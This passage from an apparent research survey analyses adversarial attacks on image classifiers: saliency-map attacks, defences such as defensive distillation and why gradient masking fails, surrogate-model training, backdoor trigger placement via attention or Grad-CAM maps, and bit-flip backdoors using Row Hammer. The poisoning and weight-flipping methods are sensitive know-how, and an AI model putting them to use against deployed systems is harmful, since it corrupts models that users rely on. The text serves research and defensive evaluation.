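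Sheatsley and colleagues had to alter the map to make it interchangeable. Their version has no target class and doesn't fix in advance whether to brighten or darken a pixel. Each feature's score is the derivative of the true class's output times the sum of the other classes' derivatives, or zero if the two have the same sign. Their L0 attacks then change the single highest-scoring feature, whereas JSMA searches for pairs.

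Like the original map on logits, this map can discard useful features, such as a pixel that lowers all the logits but lowers the true class's the most. An attacker who followed only the true class's gradient would use that pixel.

The team plotted each model's accuracy against the attacker's budget, which includes computing time as well as distance. They then ranked the attacks by how far each one's curve lay above the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. Across seven datasets, how much a given part of an attack helped depended on the data, the attacker's constraints, whether the model had adversarial training, and the attack's other parts. A saliency map that helps one attack may therefore help another less, and a result for JSMA as a whole doesn't show that its map was responsible.

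### Retraining on adversarial images

The simplest defence is to train on adversarial images. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial digits to the MNIST training set, trained a new network, and ran JSMA against it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. Applied to the original results, these changes mean roughly 90% success instead of 97%, and about 43 changed pixels instead of 32.

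They computed new maps on the retrained network, so the improvement doesn't come only from the network recognising old adversarial images. But it was modest, and they called the analysis preliminary.

Later forms of adversarial training generate new adversarial images throughout training. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that two gradient attacks generally must change more values to fool adversarially trained models, and interprets this as greater robustness to sparse changes in particular. This evidence is indirect because neither attack directly minimises the number of changed values.

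In the GRS experiments, changing ten pixels brought a standard CIFAR-10 model down to 0.1% accuracy. Models trained against small changes across the whole image kept between 3.1% and 11.8% accuracy with 20 changed pixels, so this training gives little protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. Two models trained specifically against few-pixel attacks kept 34.8% and 58.0%. The better of these two defences still fails on many images eleven years after the first retraining test, but it helps far more than the original retraining did.

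Another defence is to detect adversarial images. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector that caught Sparse-PGD images with 10 to 100 changed pixels almost perfectly. These images were ready-made, so the results don't measure how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade both it and the classifier.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot's team also proposed defensive distillation, which for a while seemed to stop JSMA almost completely. The defender trains two networks of the same size. While training the first, the defender divides its logits by a constant *T*, the temperature, before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The first network then labels the training images with probabilities, such as 80% for 7 and 20% for 1, and the second network learns from these labels at the same temperature. After training, the defender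 sets *T* back to 1 and uses the second network.

On MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at a distillation temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Distilled networks therefore seemed far more robust.

Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, so the softmax receives very large inputs once the division is removed. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in their ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. With logits this large, the top class gets a probability of almost exactly 1, and the others get probabilities so small that the computer often rounds them and their derivatives to zero.

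The two-pixel classifier from the start shows why this doesn't protect the model. Its cat and dog logits are 2 − x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ + x₂. Suppose a defender multiplies both by 100:

| | Original classifier | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of dog at x₁ = 0.2 | 0.27 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Its derivative with respect to x₁ | 0.983 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Value of x₁ at which the label flips | 0.4 | 0.4 |

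The derivative is now almost zero, so a saliency map computed from the probabilities would be blank on many computers. Yet raising x₁ by only 0.2 still changes the label. Researchers call this gradient masking. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists defensive distillation as an example.

JSMA on logits also failed against distilled networks, which is harder to explain. Carlini and Wagner argue that the map gives unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones, and that larger logits magnify this problem. But multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both α and β by 100, so the same pixels score zero and the rest keep their order. Distillation must also have changed how the unlikely classes' logits respond to individual pixels. This might also explain the logit version's poor results in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, where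 the networks were likewise trained on an earlier network's outputs.

Carlini and Wagner refuted that conclusion in several ways. In their first paper on the subject, they modified JSMA by dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax and making two smaller changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, close to JSMA's original results on an undefended network. Distillation had left the network about as vulnerable as before, and simply rescaling the logits was enough to restore the saliency map.

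Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses differences between logits, which don't vanish. It succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. For a random target, it changed 19 pixels on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, compared with 16 and 13 without distillation. When they raised the distillation temperature from 1 to 100, JSMA's success fell sharply, as in the original experiment, but the L2 distance their attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

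They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients, by crafting images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and submitting them to the distilled one. When the confidence setting was high enough, the images almost always transferred. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, later revised the defence and claimed that the revised version resisted some of the newer attacks.

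### Misleading gradients in newer defences

A gradient can also be misleading when it hasn't vanished. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* finds that, for the two CIFAR-10 models trained against few-pixel attacks, the gradient's predictions of the effect of changing a pixel were negatively correlated with the true effects. The highest-ranked pixels tended to be worse choices than lower-ranked ones.

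Under Sparse-PGD, the attack used in their training, the two models seemed to keep 75.0% and 80.5% accuracy. Sparse-RS, which does not use gradients, reduced this to 35.2% and 61.4%. Unlike the distilled networks, these models are more robust than standard ones, but an evaluation using only gradient-based attacks would have overstated their robustness considerably.

A blank or scattered saliency map isn't evidence that a model is safe. Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to test a model with a strong attack and to check whether adversarial images made using an undefended model also fool it. A random search such as Sparse-RS adds a check that needs no gradients.

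### Getting gradients without the weights

An attacker who trains a surrogate on the victim model's outputs needs enough useful images to send it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues generate these images with Jacobian-based data augmentation in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*.

The attacker starts with a small set of images, asks the victim to label them, and trains a first surrogate. For each image *x*, the attacker then computes the derivatives of the surrogate's output for the victim's label, and creates a new image:

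x + λ × sign(∂F_label/∂x).

Every pixel's value changes by the same small amount λ, up if its derivative is positive and down if negative. The attacker sends the new images to the victim model, adds them to the training set with the victim's outputs, and trains the surrogate again. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 3,200 after five rounds. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, and training on them improves the surrogate more than training on random images would.

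Jacobian-based dataset augmentation and saliency maps both start from the Jacobian, but the augmentation uses only the signs of one row. It moves a pixel with a derivative of 4 exactly as far as one with a derivative of 0.01, so it doesn't rank pixels or select a region. It also has no target class, and its purpose is to produce informative training images, whether or not they are misclassified. An attacker uses a saliency map only afterwards, if they run JSMA on the finished surrogate.

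Sparse-RS also works without the victim's weights. It needs no surrogate, but it needs the victim's class scores, and in the 2026 comparison it was allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. Once an attacker has trained a surrogate, crafting another image on it takes no queries.

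## Choosing where a backdoor trigger goes in an image

An attacker could use a surrogate model's saliency maps to find the image regions where a clean model responds most strongly, and put the trigger there. This might let the victim model learn the trigger from fewer poisoned images, or learn a fainter one.

A limited search found no study that uses the JSMA score to place triggers or poisoned pixels. The closest work uses other importance maps. *ATTEQ-NN* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses an attention map, and *Let's Focus* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2024) uses Grad-CAM. Both papers report much higher success than with a trigger in a corner, but their experiments also change things other than the trigger's location.

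### Why a sensitive area might help

Suppose that on a typical image, a clean model's logit for the target class is 6 lower than its logit for the true class. Adding a small white square over a sensitive area narrows this gap by 4, while adding it in an empty corner doesn't narrow it at all. Poisoned training then has to close the remaining gap of 2 if the trigger is in the sensitive area, or the full gap of 6 if it is in the corner.

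How fast training closes the gap depends on how much the trigger changes the features that reach the network's last layer. Let h be the list of those features for an image without the trigger, and h + d the list with it. The trigger changes the target's logit by wₜ · d, where wₜ holds the last layer's weights for the target. One training step on a poisoned image, with the usual loss −log Fₜ and a learning rate η, increases that effect by

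η (1 − Fₜ) (h · d + |d|²).

The first term in the second bracket varies with the image, but |d|² is always positive. If moving the trigger to a better location doubles every entry of d, |d|² quadruples, and the last layer can learn the trigger from fewer poisoned images.

By this argument, the trigger should go where it changes the features a lot, in any direction. The JSMA score is zero for a pixel that raises every logit equally, even though the last layer might learn a lot from a trigger there. So even if placing the trigger in a sensitive area helps, the JSMA score may not be the best way to find one.

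A trigger could also work worse in a sensitive area, because objects look different from image to image and a trigger on top of them changes the features differently each time. Its effect is more consistent on a plain background. Training usually changes the earlier layers too, so they can become sensitive to a mark they used to ignore, as they presumably did for the small "x" in the corner of the BadNets digits. Sensitivity should therefore matter most when the earlier layers are frozen, poisoned images are scarce or the trigger is faint.

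A trigger on the object also hides part of it, which weakens the evidence for the true class. This can raise the attack's success rate even if the model has learned little about the trigger.

### What the map has to get right

An attacker who only supplies data needs the surrogate model's saliency map to resemble the victim model's. Transfer tests by Combey and colleagues suggest that the two models' sensitivities differ somewhat. But the attacker only has to find the right general area for the trigger, which is easier to predict than individual pixels. Gong and colleagues argue that accurate models with different designs usually rely on the same features, such as a deer's antlers.

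The map must also still apply after the model is trained on the poisoned images. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) shows that an attacker can use training to change a saliency map deliberately. In one version of the attack, the loss function penalises any difference between the map of a triggered image and a preset map that highlights only the image's border. Another version lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest. Because these attacks are designed to change the map, they don't show that ordinary poisoning would also change it.

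In *SoK*, a systematic study of backdoor triggers, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared Grad-CAM maps for clean CIFAR-10 models and models backdoored through ordinary poisoning. The trigger was a black square in the top-left corner. On images without the square, the clean and backdoored models' maps looked similar for three of the four network designs. When the square was present, the clean models' maps barely changed, but the backdoored models' maps shifted to the square. The fourth design, AlexNet, learned the backdoor poorly, and its map covered the whole image.

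A successful trigger doesn't need to be in an area that was already important, since the corner trigger worked even though the clean models didn't rely on that corner. An attacker might still find the stable maps on ordinary images encouraging.

A fixed trigger needs one saliency map that works for many images. An attacker can average the images' maps, but the average is only informative if the objects tend to be in similar places. If they are, putting the trigger in the middle of the image might work just as well without a map.

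### The attention map in ATTEQ-NN

Gong and colleagues assume a malicious company that trains a model for a customer and controls the whole process. Although this attacker could differentiate the victim's model, the map comes from a separate classifier, a residual attention network with 92 layers and six attention modules. Each module computes features T and a set of weights S, and outputs

(1 + S) × T,

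which amplifies the features in heavily weighted places. The last module's output serves as the attention map. For a 32 by 32 image it has only 8 by 8 cells, and the attacker enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation.

The attacker computes saliency maps for a random set of clean images from the target class and keeps the map closest to their average. To match the area of an *l* × *l* square trigger, the attacker uses the *l*² pixels with the highest values in that map as the trigger mask, whether or not they are adjacent.

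The attention map shows where images of the *target* class contain useful information. The attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes, whose important features may be in different places. A JSMA map would start from those other images and score the changes that push them towards the target class.

Once the mask is fixed, the attacker picks a neuron in the victim's model that target-class images often activate, and adjusts the trigger's pixel values to increase that neuron's activation. The full attack alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the model, and every other round of retraining uses only clean images.

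The results include GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs, and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. RobNet is an earlier attack that also fits the trigger's pattern to the model. The clean accuracies are those of the backdoored models on ordinary images:

| Dataset and share of images poisoned | BadNets success | RobNet success | ATTEQ-NN success | BadNets clean accuracy | ATTEQ-NN clean accuracy |
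|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3% | 10.34% | 65.79% | 86.84% | 90.92% | 88.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 93.93% | 95.62% | 97.29% | 90.02% | 88.90% |
| GTSRB, 0.3% | 22.01% | 26.81% | 90.88% | 92.57% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.1% | 1.29% | 17.01% | 96.53% | 73.57% | 74.55% |
| ImageNette, 5% | 11.52% | 60.31% | 88.82% | 91.49% | 91.95% |

ATTEQ-NN's advantage over BadNets is largest when there are few poisoned images, as expected if triggers work better in sensitive areas. But the two attacks also differ in trigger pattern and training procedure, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

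A second experiment comes closer. Gong and colleagues compared a square in the bottom-right corner with an attention mask of the same number of pixels, and left out the alternating training. In both cases they fitted the trigger's pattern to the model. These are the success rates for the corner square, followed by those for the attention mask:

| Dataset | 1 pixel | 4 pixels | 9 pixels | 16 pixels |
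|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Flower, 32 by 32 images | 18.5% → 29.0% | 32.0% → 42.0% | 48.5% → 74.5% | 51.0% → 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9% → 55.6% | 58.3% → 95.6% | 91.0% → 97.7% | 95.6% → 98.1% |
| GTSRB | 78.7% → 87.7% | 75.0% → 97.0% | 93.5% → 94.7% | 91.7% → 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% → 95.4% | 97.3% → 99.6% | 99.4% → 99.8% | 99.2% → 99.3% |

The attention mask also had a higher success rate in all eight comparisons on larger images. On ImageNette, for example, it raised success from 79.1% to 88.1% with 64 pixels. Clean accuracy rose in some comparisons and fell in others, always by less than three percentage points.

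The single-pixel results are the most informative because one pixel can't differ in shape, so only its location and optimised colour can explain the gains of about 2 to 11 points. With more pixels, the attention mask can also scatter the trigger or give it an irregular outline, and the trigger's pattern differs from that of the corner square.

On CIFAR-10, the gap probably narrows as triggers grow because the corner square already succeeds 95.6% of the time at 16 pixels, which leaves little room for improvement. Gong and colleagues say it narrows because a larger corner square is more likely to include important pixels, but that doesn't fit the small flower images, where the gap widens from 10.5 to 47 points as triggers grow.

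The experiment compares the attention mask with only one other trigger location, the bottom-right corner, which may be an unusually bad one. It doesn't test a random position, the centre or an area with low attention values, so the results show that the mask works better than this corner, but not that the attention values explain why.

### Grad-CAM in the federated attack

Arazzi and Nocera study federated transfer learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without exchanging their data. A server first trains a network on public images and sends it to the clients. They keep the convolutional layers, which extract image features, frozen and retrain only the final layers on their private images. The server then averages their updates.

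This setting nearly meets all three requirements for the map. A malicious client has the real feature extractor, which can't change during the attack, and computes a new Grad-CAM map for each image. The map can still shift a little because Grad-CAM's gradients pass through the final layers, which continue to train.

The attacker selects the areas where the map exceeds a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 and fills them with random noise. The attacker then adjusts the noise step by step to bring the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on the altered images closer to the same gradient on real images of the target class. The resulting trigger contains features of the target class and covers the features that identified the original object.

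In the main experiments, three of ten clients were malicious. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10, and SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The two corner columns come from a separate comparison, in which Arazzi and Nocera adjusted the noise in the same way but put the trigger in a fixed corner:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without and with the attack | Ordinary square trigger | Adjusted corner trigger | Corner trigger, object covered with noise | Grad-CAM trigger |
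|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8%, 81.3% | 17.6% | 32.3% | 40.0% | 91.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.0%, 70.2% | 11.6% | 22.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| SVHN | 90.0%, 89.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 72.1% |
| GTSRB | 95.0%, 94.7% | 5.4% | 18.9% | 33.3% | 86.5% |

Covering the object's main features with random noise while leaving the trigger in the corner adds 4 to 16 points, so some of the advantage of Grad-CAM placement comes from hiding the object. Moving the trigger onto the object adds another 47 to 53 points, which looks like strong evidence that placement itself matters.

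However, much of that difference may come from the trigger's size. The Grad-CAM trigger can cover a large part of the object, while the description of the experiment gives no size for the corner patch. Arazzi and Nocera used LPIPS, which compares two images through a neural network's features, to measure how much each trigger changes an image's appearance. Their trigger scored 0.1346 on CIFAR-10, about 90 times the ordinary square's 0.0015. They also found that success drops at high thresholds, which they attribute to the area being too small to hold the target's features or cover the object. They report results for whichever threshold worked best, an advantage that a corner patch of fixed size doesn't have.

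It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the poisoning. The attacker fits the trigger to a known feature extractor, much as in an evasion attack, so the trigger might fool the model without any malicious training. On three of the four datasets, success hardly changed as the share of malicious clients varied from 10% to 50%. With one malicious client among 100, it stayed above 60% on every dataset. Arazzi and Nocera interpret this as robustness, but they don't report how often the trigger fools an unpoisoned model. That rate could be high, in which case the attacker would mainly be using Grad-CAM to craft adversarial images.

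### The effect of position alone

Abad and colleagues compared different positions for triggers of the same pattern and size. They trained more than 10,000 backdoored models and ran each experiment five times. The trigger was a square in one of the four corners or the middle of the image, with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height. They also varied its colour and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images.

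On MNIST and CIFAR-10, trigger squares smaller than 8% worked about equally well in every corner but worse in the middle, where the success rate was around 10% for every network except AlexNet. At 8%, position made little difference. The weaker results in the middle don't fit well with the idea that placing triggers in sensitive areas helps, because the objects in these datasets are usually in the middle.

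TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, gave the opposite result. Squares in the middle worked well, but those in the corners mostly had success rates near zero. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in TinyImageNet aren't centred, unlike those in the other two datasets. They conclude that no position is best for every dataset.

Testing a trigger in only one colour can make a location look worse than it is. A black square almost disappears against the black background of an MNIST digit, so it fails in the corners for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. In the middle of CIFAR-10 images, small black and white squares failed on all networks except AlexNet, but green ones worked.

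The study doesn't test sensitivity-guided placement, since none of the positions came from a saliency map. Like Arazzi and Nocera, it uses networks with mostly frozen feature extractors. Arazzi and Nocera expect a frozen extractor to discard unfamiliar features such as a small square, but this evidently isn't always true, because corner squares often succeeded on CIFAR-10. With ResNet, 8% squares in a corner succeeded over 90% of the time with only 1% of the images poisoned. One possible reason is that Abad and colleagues took their extractors from networks trained on ImageNet and let some of the layers adapt.

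### What moving a trigger at test time measures

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested whether a backdoor still works when its trigger moves after training. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets trigger, a 3 by 3 black and grey square in the bottom-right corner. When they moved the square by 2 or 3 pixels at test time, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

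The trigger moved only after training, so the experiment measures whether the model recognises it somewhere new. It doesn't compare models trained with triggers in different places. A model trained with the square 3 pixels further in might also have reached 100%.

Other results from Li and colleagues support this reading. Flipping the test images horizontally reduced the trigger's success from 100% to 1.1% on VGG-19, although the opposite corner, where the flip puts the trigger, is probably not much less sensitive. They also propose randomly transforming the poisoned images during training, so that the model learns to recognise the trigger in several positions. This makes the backdoor far more robust to such changes.

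Flipping images did not weaken one attack in Li and colleagues' comparison, which succeeded 95.6% of the time before flipping and 95.7% after. The attack uses a method from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that poisons images without changing their labels. That paper recommends repeating the trigger pattern in all four corners, with each copy mirrored to match. If they followed this advice, flipping an image would leave the trigger unchanged, which would explain the result.

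*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* recommends placing the trigger in all four corners because many trainers augment their data with random cropping and flipping. Cropping can cut off a trigger near the edge, so the model trains on fewer complete copies than the attacker supplied. A trigger in the middle could then work better than one in a corner simply because it survives cropping.

### Regions that keep target classes apart

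*SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses image regions to keep the triggers for different classes apart. The attacker supplies poisoned data without access to the victim's model, and wants a separate trigger for every class so that any class can be the target. Because a backdoor works less reliably when its trigger is moved, triggers in different places should interfere less with each other.

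One method divides the image into a grid and puts each trigger in a small square block, surrounded by empty space in case data augmentation shifts it. Each block can hold a different trigger in each of the three colour channels. On a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, an 8 by 8 block takes up a 16 by 16 cell including its margin, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible targets. A 256 by 256 image with 12 by 12 blocks has room for 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 targets.

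The class number determines the trigger's block and colour channel, so its placement doesn't depend on sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues poisoned 6% of the images, or 0.6% for each of the ten classes. With a PreActResNet18 network, the attack's success rate was at least 99.0% for every class and averaged 99.72%. Clean accuracy was 93.68%, about 0.9 points lower than without the attack. Average success was also above 99% on GTSRB and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

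An attacker can therefore succeed nearly every time without looking for sensitive areas. But these results can't show whether some blocks are easier to learn than others, because success rates this close to 100% would hide a difference, and the triggers also vary in channel and in whether their pattern runs horizontally or vertically.

Yin and colleagues offer a proof that an invisible trigger stops working when moved to a place that doesn't overlap the original. The proof treats the network as a simpler kind of model and assumes as many poisoned images as clean ones, far more than in their experiments. It shows that the target class's probability falls below one half, but with more than two classes, the target can still be the most probable.

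Separate regions may not be necessary. When Yin and colleagues put a horizontal and a vertical trigger in the same block and channel, each with a different target, the triggers succeeded 90.8% and 89.2% of the time. They tested the importance of other parts of the attack by removing them one by one, but they did not test the separate regions this way.

### What a fair test would hold constant

None of these experiments compares a sensitive area with other areas while keeping everything else the same:

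| Study | Trigger pattern | Trigger size | Locations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Optimised for each location | Same number of pixels, different shape | Attention mask, bottom-right corner |
| Arazzi and Nocera | Optimised for each location | Size of corner patch not given | Grad-CAM area, fixed corner |
| Abad and colleagues | Same | Same | Four corners, middle |
| Li and colleagues | Same | Same | Original position, positions shifted after training |

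A fair test would place the same trigger in the highest-scoring area, the lowest-scoring area, the middle, a corner and a random position that stays fixed within each training run. The trigger's size and shape, the poisoned images, the network and the training settings would be the same for every location. Because results vary between runs, the test would also need several models per location. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) includes the same black square at a fixed location and at a random one, but if the square moves from image to image, the model has to learn a harder task.

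The middle of the image is an important control because saliency maps often highlight it anyway. If the highest-scoring area does no better than the middle, the attacker gains nothing by computing a map. Every location tested should be far enough from the edge to survive cropping, and the trigger should contain both light and dark pixels so that it stands out against any background.

Optimising the trigger pattern for each location would show which combination of pattern and location works best, which an attacker may well want to know. But a higher success rate could then come from either the pattern or the location. The experimenters could test once with a fixed pattern and once with optimised patterns, and report the results separately.

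They should also add the trigger to images and run them through a clean model, to find out how much of the success is due to poisoning. Suppose the results look like this:

| Location | Success on a clean model | Success on a poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive area | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| Corner | 0% | 70% | 70 points |

The trigger has a higher success rate in the sensitive area, but poisoning raises the rate more in the corner. An attacker who only wants misclassified images would still choose the sensitive area. However, the result would be weak evidence that sensitivity makes a backdoor easier to learn, because 30 of the sensitive area's 90 points come from the square hiding or changing the object.

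The share of poisoned images must be neither too low nor too high for the test to show differences between locations. In the BadNets results that Gong and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rises from 10.34% with 3% of the images poisoned to 93.93% with 5%. A test at 1% might find that every location fails, and one at 20% that every location succeeds. Repeating the test at several rates would show how many poisoned images each location needs to reach, say, 50% success, which directly measures the promised reduction in poisoned images. Varying the trigger's brightness in the same way would show whether a sensitive area allows a fainter pattern.

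To test the JSMA score, researchers would compute the maps on a surrogate model whose starting weights, and ideally design, differ from the victim's. They would average the scores over many images outside the target class and use the averages to rank windows the size of the trigger. Running the same comparison with Grad-CAM and with the plain gradient of the target class's logit would show whether the JSMA formula adds anything to simpler maps.

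## Sensitivity used to choose neurons, training images and other features

A backdoor attacker can use sensitivity to choose which neurons a trigger should excite, as well as where to place the trigger. *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) chooses the neurons by computing the JSMA score on them instead of on pixels. Its attacker never touches the training data, but plants the backdoor after the victim has trained and deployed the network, by changing a few bits of its weights in the computer's memory.

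One way to change those bits is Row Hammer, in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. The attacker must know the network's architecture, its weights and where the weights are stored in memory, and needs a small set of clean images, 256 in most of the experiments. The victim's model already exists and the attacker can differentiate it, which removes the main obstacle to using a saliency map for a backdoor.

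### From pixels to neurons

A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of activations, h, and its last layer turns h into class scores. ProFlip treats h as the input and the last layer as the whole classifier. The Jacobian still has one row per class, but each column now corresponds to a neuron, with 512 neurons in ResNet-18 and 4,096 in VGG-16. For each neuron, α measures how fast the target class's output rises with the neuron's activation, and β measures the same for all the other classes together.

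The attacker then runs the JSMA loop on each clean image. Each round raises the highest-scoring pair of neurons by 0.1, and the loop drops a neuron from the search set once its value falls outside the image's original range of activations. The loop stops when the last layer outputs the target class or the total change reaches a limit. Because one fixed trigger must work on every image, the attacker keeps only the neurons that the loop selected for all of them. For ResNet-18, this left 30 neurons on CIFAR-10 and 36 on ImageNet; for VGG-16, it left 35 on CIFAR-10 and 154 on SVHN. The attacker presumably leaves out images that the network already assigns to the target class, because the loop would select no neurons for them and so no neuron would be common to all images.

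The map is more reliable here than on pixels. The last layer is usually a plain weighted sum,

Zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢhᵢ + bⱼ, so ∂Zⱼ/∂hᵢ = Wⱼᵢ.

If the attacker differentiates the logits, the Jacobian is the matrix of last-layer weights, which is the same for every image and stays accurate however much a neuron's activation changes. If the attacker differentiates the softmax probabilities, the scores would vary from image to image. Chen and colleagues don't specify which they used.

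### Exciting the neurons and changing the weights

An attacker can change a neuron's activation only by changing the image, so the second stage creates a trigger that excites the chosen neurons. On the small images, the trigger is a square of about 10 by 10 pixels in the bottom-right corner. The saliency map does not affect the trigger's position. The attacker adjusts the trigger's colours by gradient descent to push the chosen neurons' activations towards 10, a deliberately high value, and to make the network output the target class.

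In the third stage, the attacker looks for weights to change. The network stores each weight as an eight-bit whole number, multiplied by a constant. A weight stored as 5, or 00000101 in binary, becomes 69 if the bit worth 64 flips, so one flip can make a weight almost fourteen times as large. To find the best candidate, the attacker scores each weight by

|gradient of the attack's loss| × how far the weight can rise,

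and considers only weights whose increase would reduce the loss. Taylor JSMA uses the same idea when it multiplies a pixel's derivatives by the pixel's remaining room. The loss here measures how far triggered images are from the target class and the chosen neurons from their target activation. The attacker picks the most sensitive group of weights, then a single weight within it, and tries 20 possible values for that weight. The best value is the one that helps the backdoor most without causing too many errors on clean images. The search continues, one weight at a time, until the attack succeeds 94% of the time or has used 100 bit flips.

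| Dataset and network | Trigger alone, weights unchanged | Success after bit flips | Weights changed | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.96% | 97.9% | 2 | 12 | 93.1%, 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.63% | 94.8% | 3 | 16 | 89.7%, 88.1% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 83.46% | 94.5% | 5 | 20 | 98.6%, 95.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 44.22% | 94.3% | 3 | 15 | 69.0%, 67.6% |

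The 12 flipped bits are a tiny fraction of ResNet-18's roughly 88 million weight bits. But much of the attack's success comes from the trigger alone. On VGG-16, the trigger fools the unaltered network more than 80% of the time, as an evasion attack would, and changing the weights adds only 10 or 11 percentage points.

The number of flips also depends heavily on the trigger's size. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a trigger covering 6.25% of the image succeeded 25.65% of the time by itself, and the attacker needed 42 flips to reach 91.13%. A trigger covering 11.82% succeeded 66.3% of the time by itself, and three flips raised this to 96.6%.

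To check the neuron stage, Chen and colleagues set the chosen neurons to 10 and all the others to random values within their usual range. The network then output the target class every time, so the chosen neurons are enough to control the label. But the test had no comparison group, and 30 neurons chosen in a simpler way might also have been enough when set to such a high value.

### What the saliency score adds to a gradient ranking

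*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes an earlier bit-flip attack, Targeted Bit Trojan, that ranks the same neurons more simply. The attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, considers only the weights leading to the target class, and chooses the neurons whose gradients are largest in absolute value. The attacker then creates a trigger that drives those neurons' activations towards 10, and retrains only the weights connecting them to the target class. Finally, the attacker flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights.

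TBT and ProFlip thus differentiate the same layer with respect to different things. With the usual loss, the gradient for the weight from neuron *i* to target *t* is

∂loss/∂Wₜᵢ = (Fₜ − y) × hᵢ,

added up over the clean images, where *y* is 1 for images of the target class and 0 for the rest. The TBT ranking therefore depends on how active a neuron is, with more weight on images where the network's probability for the target is wrong. It doesn't use the neuron's current weights directly, whereas the saliency score on logits uses nothing else. Two invented neurons show how the rankings can disagree:

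| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on ordinary images | 5 | 0.5 |
| Weight to the target class | 0.1 | 2 |
| Sum of weights to the other classes | −0.2 | −3 |
| TBT gradient, up to a common factor | 5 | 0.5 |
| Saliency score | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Rise in target logit if the trigger sets the activation to 10 | 0.5 | 19 |

A ranks higher under TBT, while B ranks higher under the saliency score. B is much better for a trigger acting on an unaltered network. A's small weight matters less in TBT because the attacker will change it. Raising either neuron's target weight by 0.5 raises the target's logit on a triggered image by 5. On a clean image, the same change raises the logit by 2.5 for A but only 0.25 for B, so changing A's weight is more likely to cause errors on clean images.

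The saliency score also accounts for the neuron's effect on the other classes, and its sign conditions exclude neurons that the trigger should suppress. TBT can select these neurons because it uses an absolute value.

These are good reasons to expect the saliency map to pick better neurons, and ProFlip does need far fewer flips than TBT. But a third attack, Hardly Perceptible Trojan (HPT), makes it doubtful that the choice of neurons explains the difference. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, don't rank neurons. Their trigger combines a faint pattern over the whole image with small shifts in pixel positions, and they optimise it together with the bit flips while limiting the number of flips.

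| Dataset and network | TBT: success, bits | ProFlip: success, bits | HPT: success, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.2%, 413 | 97.9%, 12 | 98.7%, 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.5%, 557 | 94.8%, 16 | 93.8%, 10 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 73.8%, 565 | 94.5%, 20 | 82.2%, 23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.9%, 568 | 97.4%, 19 | 97.6%, 14 |

HPT needs about as few flips as ProFlip, but is clearly weaker on SVHN. Bai and colleagues took the ProFlip figures from the ProFlip paper and attacked networks they had trained themselves, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. The gap between these two attacks and TBT is too large to explain that way. Most of it could be because TBT changes a fixed number of weights and has no penalty for flipping more bits, while ProFlip and HPT directly keep the number of flips down.

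TBT can also use fewer flips if the attacker accepts more errors on clean images. Its best-known result is 92% success with 84 flips on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to about 82%. With 413 flips, clean accuracy was about 89%, a loss of 2.8 points, the same as ProFlip's on that dataset and network.

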